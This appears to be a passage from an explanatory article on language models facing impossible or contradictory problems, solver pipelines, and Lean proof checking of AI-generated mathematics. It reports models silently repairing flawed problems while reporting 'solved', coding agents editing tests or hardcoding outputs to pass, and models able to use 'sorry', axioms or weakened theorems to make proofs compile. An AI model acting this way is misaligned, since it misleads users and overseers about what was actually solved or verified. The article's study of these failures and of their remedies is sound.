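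Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, applied this design to mechanics. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of problems, each with a solvable version and one made impossible by changing a single value or assumption. The impossible versions contain five kinds of flaw, with six pairs of each:

- A beam has to carry more than the load at which it collapses.
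- A beam rests on a bed that can push but not pull, and a gauge reading contradicts the calculated lift at one end.
- A curved strip is supposed to snap from one shape to another, but it is too flat to do so.
- A turbine disk spins faster than its bursting speed.
- A disk is said to stay tight on its shaft after a spin test that would have loosened it.

Two independent programs solved every problem, and their answers had to agree to within one part in a million. A third program confirmed the flaws in the strip problem and the two kinds of beam problem.

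The prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with a status, either "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if it chose "cannot solve" or left out a required answer. Rejecting an impossible problem was correct, and rejecting its solvable twin was a false alarm. These are the results of the first run, with every figure out of 30:

| Model | Solvable problems solved | Impossible problems rejected | False alarms |
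|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 28 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 22 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 20 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
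| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems without recognizing the flaw in any of them, so its score is not evidence that it can spot flaws. It also rejected 14 of the solvable twins, and every time its only stated reason was the difficulty of calculating by hand. In 275 of their 279 rejections, the other 13 models named the flaw that the researchers had planted.

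A model's skill at solving problems doesn't fully explain how often it rejects impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved more of the solvable problems than GPT-5.5 did, but rejected only a quarter as many impossible ones. On the 25 pairs whose solvable version Opus 4.8 got right, it rejected the impossible version five times. A model can also reject an impossible problem when it can't solve the solvable version, since a solution needs several correct numbers and a rejection may need only the calculation that exposes the flaw.

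A perfect score on these 30 pairs doesn't mean a model reliably rejects impossible problems. On 20 further pairs about standard, single-topic mechanics, Opus 5.5 rejected 18 of the flawed versions, GPT-6 Astra 16 and GPT-5.6 Sol 13. All three rejected all 20 when a prompt told them to check and offered a "flawed" status. The seven best solvers often missed these simpler flaws without examining the premise, which never happened with the harder flaws. The two sets contain different types of flaw, so simplicity may not explain the difference.

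### Stating the flaw and reporting success

In one of the beam problems, the data imply that the left end of the beam lifts by 3.49 mm. The solvable version gives a gauge reading that agrees, while the impossible version says that the same end moved down by 2.84 mm. Four models handled the impossible version in four ways:

- GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and chose "cannot solve".
- Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge, solved for the lifted beam and chose "solved".
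- Sonnet 5 compared the reading with its picture of the beam, but took it as confirmation that the end had stayed down.
- Haiku 4.5 used the reading as given and built its answer on it.

Fable 5.1's reply is typical of the recent models' failures. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems, and all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model solved a repaired version of the problem and marked the original as "solved". Eight of these repairs disregarded a gauge reading. In the twelfth reply, Opus 5 calculated with the impossible load and gave a number that fits no possible state of the beam.

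Older models more often failed before noticing the contradiction. In 14 of the 30 problems, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses, but in five of those eight it still gave numbers for a state that can't exist.

Language models coded the misses, and no human expert checked the coding. For the 11 repairs, however, the numbers the models returned are evidence that doesn't depend on the coding. The eight gauge replies gave the solution that is correct when the gauge reading is left out, which a model would be unlikely to reach if it had treated the reading as correct.

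Opus 5's miss rate of 12 in 90 is less certain than the description of its replies. The model rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs. About a day later it rejected only 12, with the same prompts and the same reported model name, although it still solved 28 of the solvable versions. Yang and Wang can't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its behavior varies more than the first three runs suggested. They didn't code the new replies, so it isn't known in how many of the 18 new misses the model stated the flaw.

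### Offering "flawed" as an answer

In that second round, Yang and Wang also tested four Claude models with a different status field, over the same period as the original one. The new field offered "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect and a one-sentence reason. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. The table shows how the results changed from the original field to the new one. Sonnet 5's figures are out of 16 because a usage limit cut its run short, and the others are out of 30.

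| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Solvable problems solved | Both versions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The wording of the options may explain part of the change. "Cannot solve" can sound like an admission of inability, an odd choice for a model that has just solved a repaired version, while "flawed" describes the problem. But the new field also listed types of defect, including contradictory and physically impossible data, which hinted at what to look for. In most of its earlier misses, Opus 4.8 hadn't stated the flaw, yet with the new field it rejected everything. This suggests that the field made it check more carefully as well as report differently.

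However, the new field lowered accuracy on solvable problems for three of the four models. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 also went from no false alarms to two each. Sonnet 5.5 already rejected nearly all the impossible problems, and it handled slightly fewer pairs correctly with the new field.

An instruction to check worked about as well as the new field. On nine of the pairs, five Claude models together rejected 18 of 45 impossible problems with neither change, 43 with only the instruction and 43 with only the new field. Models can therefore use "cannot solve" for an impossible problem when the prompt makes clear what to do. But the instruction also said not to solve a flawed problem, so the result doesn't show whether the models checked better or had a clearer rule about what to do next. Yang and Wang also ran these versions at different times, and Opus 5's instability makes such comparisons risky.

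### Recommendations and contradictory code

Requests for recommendations can also rest on a bad premise. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) contains 4,623 flawed requests about films, news, local businesses, sports products and books. In one, a user wants a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the data supplied to the model contains no type sizes. A model that recommends a book anyway has to invent its type size.

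Eleven models pointed out the flaw in 51.5% of cases on average. Two older Llama models lowered that average, and the other nine ranged from 53.8% to 60.0%. On 400 requests paired with sound versions, the models wrongly objected to 0.55% of the sound versions, so they weren't just objecting to everything.

They pointed out the problem in 62.9% of inconsistent requests but in only 10.0% of those that lacked a necessary detail. The tax models mostly showed the opposite pattern, probably because no one can calculate tax without knowing the income, while a model can always suggest some film to a user who hasn't given a preference. Chen and colleagues count such a suggestion as a failure, which seems strict, since the user can ask for another.

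Chen and colleagues scored the trace and the reply separately for seven models that expose their traces. Detection was highest when traces were moderately longer than average, with 84.1% of those traces and 62.9% of the corresponding replies identifying the flaw. If every flaw named in a reply also appeared in its trace, about a quarter of the flaws recognized in the traces were missing from the replies. For the longest tenth of traces, fewer than one in five replies fully identified the flaw and handled it well. Harder requests may produce longer traces, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for error type and request length.

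Programming tasks can also contain contradictions. A description might ask for a list in ascending order while the test expects descending order, so no program can satisfy both. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, in which Zhong and colleagues deliberately corrupted tests in this way. Coding agents commonly edited the tests, or wrote programs that returned the expected outputs without computing them, instead of reporting the conflict. *SpecGuard* collects 22 such conflicts that arose by accident in recent GitHub projects.

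### Why models answer anyway

One explanation is that training rewards answers. Yang and Wang cite Kalai and colleagues' argument that scoring only accuracy favors answering over abstaining. Under DeepSeek's method, if one output in a group of eight guesses the expected number and seven abstain, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38. A model trained this way learns to work out what the question's author probably meant, much as DeepSeek-R1 did with the yarn. If a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, and abstaining scored zero, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

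The reward explanation also accounts for models not mentioning a flaw they noticed, because a program that checks the final number gives no credit for mentioning it. Li and colleagues add that training problems mostly have correct premises, so models have little reason to question them. Fan and colleagues attribute the length of the traces to weak limits during reinforcement learning. The effect stated in the title of *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) fits their account. None of this shows what shaped the newest models, whose developers haven't published their rewards in comparable detail.

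Another explanation is that models tend to comply with requests. S. Chen and colleagues found that models complied with illogical medical requests that they had the knowledge to recognize as wrong, and that explicit permission to refuse helped some of them. This could explain why instructions have such large effects. But the mechanics prompt already allowed "cannot solve", and Opus 5 still missed 18 of 30 problems in its later run, so permission alone isn't enough. This explanation is compatible with the one based on rewards, because a model may comply as a result of what its training rewarded.

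The third explanation is that the model is making a reasonable repair. People often mistype a number or copy the wrong reading, and a helpful colleague would say so and solve the problem they probably meant. The pattern of misses in the mechanics problems supports this explanation for the three recent models. When a strip is too flat to snap or a disk is beyond its bursting speed, the requested state can't exist, so there is nothing to calculate. The models rejected all 36 of those problems. All 12 misses came from the other three kinds of problem, which still leave something to solve if one statement is set aside. A general pressure to produce numbers should have caused some misses in the strip and disk problems too.

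The repair explanation doesn't cover every case. Opus 4.8 sometimes returned numbers for impossible states, which doesn't repair the problem. The reward explanation better fits an agent that writes a program to return the expected outputs, since that agent isn't trying to work out what the user meant. In many of the other misses, the model never recognized the flaw, so no explanation of this kind is needed.

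### When a silent repair is harmless

A silent repair does no harm if every plausible correction leads to the same answer, as with Ben's receipt in the permit problem. It is also harmless if the slip, such as a misspelled unit, has only one sensible reading. The yarn problem meets neither condition, because its plausible corrections give 273, 364 and 546 yards. The tax cases don't either, since a couple may owe a different amount filing jointly than filing separately.

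The model may also discard the true statement. Yang and Wang planted the gauge reading as the flaw, so ignoring it gave the right solution to the intended problem. On a real site, the gauge might be accurate and the description of the bed wrong. If the model then resolved the contradiction without mentioning it, the engineer would not know to investigate.

A user who mistyped one number may be better served by a reply that points out the conflict and gives the answer under each possible correction than by one that withholds the answer. That reply would be a success in Li and colleagues' test, but it would be a miss in Yang and Wang's if the model marked the problem "solved".

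The stricter scoring makes sense when a program reads the reply. In 5 of the 11 repairs by recent models, the explanation appeared only in the text around the structured answer. An engineer reading the whole reply could see that the model had changed the problem, but a program that extracted only the status and the numbers would treat them as a solution to the original problem.

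## Solvers and proof checkers that carry out or verify the steps

A developer can have a solver do the deduction instead of the language model. The model translates the problem into formulas, the solver derives what follows from them by fixed rules, and the model reports the result. A proof checker instead tests every line of a finished proof supplied by a person or a model.

### The permit question as formulas

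For the permit question, the model might write P(x) for "x holds a permit", F(x) for "x paid the fee" and R(x) for "x has a receipt". In the formulas, ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

| | Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every permit holder paid the fee | ∀x (P(x) → F(x)) |
| 2 | Everyone who paid the fee has a receipt | ∀x (F(x) → R(x)) |
| 3 | Ana holds a permit | P(ana) |
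| Question | Does Ana have a receipt? | R(ana) |

One common kind of solver tests whether a set of formulas is satisfiable. To check whether R(ana) follows from the three premises, a program adds its negation, ¬R(ana), to them. Formulas 1 and 3 give F(ana), and formula 2 then gives R(ana), which contradicts the negation. The solver outputs "unsatisfiable", so R(ana) follows and the model outputs "yes".

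Now suppose the problem also states that Ana did not pay, which becomes formula 4, ¬F(ana). The same test again outputs "unsatisfiable", and the program again reports "yes", but this time the premises are unsatisfiable even without the negated conclusion. The program would also answer "yes" if a user asked whether Ana has no receipt, because contradictory premises entail everything.

The program therefore has to test the premises on their own first. Three tests are enough to separate the possible cases:

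| Formulas tested | Original premises | Receipt rule missing | "Ana did not pay" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises alone | Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
| Premises and ¬R(ana) | Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
| Premises and R(ana) | Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
| Correct report | Yes | Not determined | The premises conflict |

A pipeline that runs all three can distinguish missing information from conflicting information. In the benchmark by Islam and colleagues, "Indeterminate" could mean either.

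Many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formulas that can't all be true. Here the core is formulas 1, 3 and 4, without the receipt rule. The model can then reply, for example, that at least one of these statements must be wrong: every permit holder paid, Ana holds a permit, and Ana did not pay. Solvers don't always return the smallest core, so the program may need to drop one formula at a time and test again. If the problem contains two unrelated contradictions, the solver may report only one until someone fixes it.

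Some solvers would give no warning. Prolog, a programming language that works backward from a query through a list of rules, has no ordinary way to state "Ana did not pay" as a fact, so a Prolog program would derive the receipt and answer "yes".

### The pipelines of 2023 and their successors

*Logic-LM* (Pan et al., 2023) is an early example of this division of labor. A model translates the problem and the question into a formal language suited to the task, a solver derives the answer, and either a model or a fixed set of rules puts the answer back into words. The model only has to represent the problem correctly instead of solving it step by step.

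*LINC* (2023), by Olausson and colleagues, reports significant gains in nearly every setting it tested. The method's mistakes differed greatly in type and frequency from those of ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. This makes sense because a solver doesn't make mistakes in deduction, but a small error in one formula can make the answer wrong.

To reduce translation errors, LINC has the model translate the problem several times, solves each version and takes a majority vote (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025). Suppose 70% of translations lead to the right answer on a yes-or-no question and the errors are independent. A vote among three translations is then right 78% of the time, and a vote among five is right 84% of the time. But if the model usually misreads a sentence because of its wording, the vote will confirm the misreading.

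Faithful Chain-of-Thought, another method from 2023, also uses a solver for the derivation. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) ran it with GPT-4 and Prolog as a baseline for a pipeline built on much smaller models. That pipeline answers questions that come without premises, such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock. One model has to supply the premises from its training, and a second translates them for the solver Clingo. If the first model gets Pollock's dates wrong, the solver's steps will be valid but will start from a false premise.

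By late 2025, solvers no longer helped on every task. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) compared solvers with written reasoning on arithmetic, logic-grid puzzles and short deductions from science facts. Solvers helped on the puzzles, which require repeated backtracking, but written reasoning was still better where the deductions were short or relied on unstated knowledge.

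That study treats GPT-4o as one of the latest models, so it can't settle the question for the reasoning models of 2026. Those models have learned to backtrack, which probably removes much of the solver's advantage on small puzzles. On long puzzles, a solver still has an advantage because its errors don't accumulate, and it can report a contradiction that a model might miss.

Other researchers have tried to get the benefits of a solver without using one. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) has the model write symbolic notation in its reasoning trace, and an earlier method, LoGiPT, trained a model to imitate a solver's traces. These methods may improve the reasoning, but they lose the solver's guarantee that each step follows from the previous ones. Readers may also find an invalid step harder to doubt in neat notation than in plain English.

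### A valid proof of the wrong claim

A solver certifies that its conclusion follows from the formulas it received. It has no access to the sentences behind them.

Suppose the permit office's rule reads "Only people who paid the fee hold a permit", and Ben paid. The rule means P(x) → F(x), because holding a permit requires payment. A model misled by the word order might write F(x) → P(x), the reversed permit rule from before. The solver then derives P(ben), and the pipeline reports that Ben holds a permit. The derivation is valid, but the text doesn't support the formula it relies on.

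Other translation errors are easier to notice. If the model leaves out a bracket, the solver rejects the formula. If the model writes Paid(ana) in one place and PaidFee(ana) in another, the solver treats them as unrelated and can't complete the derivation, so it returns "not determined" for a question with a clear answer.

Mismatched names can also hide a contradiction. If the model writes "Ana did not pay the fee" as ¬PaidFee(ana) but uses Paid(x) in the rules, the premises become satisfiable and the program reports a receipt without warning. The same happens if the model treats the sentence as a mistake and omits it. DeepSeek-R1 made this kind of unstated correction in the yarn problem, and a solver given the altered premises could not have detected the change.

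### Which steps are faithful by construction

When a solver derives R(ana) from F(ana), the derivation is the computation that produced the answer, so checking that the two match requires no probe or attribution graph. The answer also depends on the formulas as the derivation implies, so deleting the receipt rule changes the output to "not determined".

*Logic-LM* describes its reasoning as guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct. That condition mixes the two meanings of "faithful" that Lee and Hockenmaier found in the literature. If the model reverses a rule, the solver's derivation still accurately records how the pipeline reached its answer, but it no longer agrees with the question.

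The guarantee doesn't cover the model's choice of formulas, which comes from its forward passes like any other text. A model might reverse the rule only when the prompt includes the line "A colleague thinks Ben holds a permit". The solver's proof would still be valid, and the colleague's opinion wouldn't appear in it. A model could also start with an answer and choose formulas that lead to it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku picked 0.8 to make its calculation end at the user's number.

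Translating a problem into formulas makes a hint's influence easier to catch, because the hint can change the answer only by changing a formula, and a reader can compare each formula with its sentence. This check works less well when a sentence is ambiguous, because a hint could push the model toward one of two defensible readings.

A model that writes the final report can also misstate the solver's result. A short program that prints "yes" or "no" based on the solver's output avoids that risk.

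### A language model as the source of facts

The Pollock pipeline had to rely on the model's memory, but a model's replies may support a claim one time and contradict it the next. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) extends a 2025 system designed to reason safely despite such inconsistency. Its reasoner carries out the deductions and queries the model only about simple statements, such as "Valium is non-addictive".

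It makes two separate requests for each statement, one to verify it and one to refute it. The combination determines the value that the reasoner uses. The last column gives the average shares for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick on proposed answers to GPQA questions:

| Model verifies it | Model refutes it | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | 21.1% |
| No | Yes | False | 37.8% |
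| Yes | Yes | Both (a "glut") | 30.1% |
| No | No | Neither (a "gap") | 11.0% |

The reasoner saves the first truth value the model gives for each statement, so that value can't change partway through a derivation. It also uses a paraconsistent logic, so a glut (a statement that is both true and false) doesn't make every other statement provable.

Allen and colleagues prove that the logic stays sound (its rules derive only what follows) and complete (they can derive everything that follows) when its values come from a language model. The theorem concerns only how the reasoner uses the values, so it would hold even if the model were wrong about every statement. They tested separately whether the values are true, using 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

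They scored the verdicts with macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives equal weight to true and false statements. Making two requests scored an average of 0.062 higher than making a single true-or-false request. But the two-request system abstained on gluts and gaps, so it gave a verdict on only about 54% of the pairs, while the single request covered all of them. Part of the gain may come from skipping harder questions.

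In one comparison, GPT models both verified and refuted 59% of the SimpleQA statements, and Claude models did so for 19.6%. Allen and colleagues interpret these cases, called gluts, as contradictions in a model's knowledge. Some gluts could instead come from the requests, if a model asked to refute a claim tends to produce a refutation.

The reasoner also used its rules to infer 712 statements about medicines from an initial 228. It found 92 gluts, including inferences that opioids are non-addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. Despite these contradictions, it could reason with the other statements.

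### How Lean checks a proof

Most research mathematics is too hard for a solver to derive, but a program can check a proof that someone else has found. Thomas Hales wanted such a check for his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Referees spent years on the proof's hundreds of pages and computer calculations and still could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

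A proof assistant is a programming language for writing statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, who uses it mainly for Mathlib, its large library of verified mathematics. With "Permit", "Paid" and "Receipt" already defined, the permit argument looks like this:

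```
theorem ana_has_receipt
  (h1 : ∀ x, Permit x → Paid x)
  (h2 : ∀ x, Paid x → Receipt x)
  (h3 : Permit ana) :
  Receipt ana := h2 ana (h1 ana h3)
```

The proof after ":=" works like a small program. The premise h1 acts as a function that takes evidence that Ana holds a permit and returns evidence that she paid. The premise h2 takes that result and returns evidence that she has a receipt. If the two functions were swapped, Lean would reject the proof because h2 would receive evidence of a permit when it requires evidence of payment.

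Lean doesn't check whether a theorem's premises are consistent, so a theorem with contradictory premises can pass the check even though it applies to nothing.

A small part of Lean called the kernel makes the final check of each proof, so a bug there could let a false theorem through. Lean has had at least one such bug. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

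A careless or dishonest proof is a more ordinary danger. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and an author can also add an axiom that assumes the difficult part. A model that has to produce code that compiles could use either, or weaken the theorem without disclosing it. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and checking the proofs against them with the tools SafeVerify and Comparator. A person then has to read only the statements and the definitions they depend on.

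### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says the release includes Lean versions of "many of the proofs". Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had one. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had released ten results and formalized the proofs in Lean, as *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes.

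OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised fourteen more, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim.

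None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the language. This is weak evidence that formalization works, because all three withdrawals trace back to a single error. Around 45% of the papers had some Lean code, so a randomly placed error would have landed in a paper without any about 55% of the time. A better reason to trust the formalized results is that a sign error that breaks a proof also stops it from compiling in Lean.

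The reliability of the rest depends largely on how well OpenAI separated good proofs from bad ones before the release. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems. If the model solved 350 of them and the selection let through just 1% of the 3,650 failures, about 37 of the roughly 387 released results, or nearly one in ten, would be wrong in ways that Lean would have caught.

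Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of OpenAI's AI-generated results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that lack a Lean proof. Human checking will be slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

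### Lean proofs that don't match the paper

Even a paper that comes with Lean code may have an unverified main theorem. According to a passage from the Xena post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "includes Lean code" could easily assume that the main theorem had been verified.

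In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), a Cambridge team, compared OpenAI's written solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, with its Lean version and found a mismatch. The code may prove the right theorem by a different route from the paper. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has verified the theorem, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why it holds would be relying on steps that Lean never checked.

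Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical language is harder than any computational problem. That result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a reader from checking the translation of a particular theorem.

The formal statement can also be weaker than the public claim. OpenAI's 1,147-page physics proof is meant to establish the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous prize problem. OpenAI first kept the proof private, but the physicists overseeing it later released its Lean code. A critical blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, points out that the official description of the problem excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes further properties, and argues that OpenAI has proved only weak existence. If that's right, the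 code can be free of errors and still not prove what the prize problem requires.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) list specification among three fatal weaknesses of automated proof. They argue, as they did in a 1979 paper with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. A flood of unreadable manuscripts, they add, uses up the attention this requires. The argument is strong for unformalized papers, which only readers can check, but weaker as an objection to Lean, because a machine-checked theorem can be reliable before anyone understands why it is true.

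An extreme case came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code, and the organization that develops Lean ran them through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof. The code is too long for anyone to read in full, but the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, so mathematicians can at least confirm that the code proves the right theorem.
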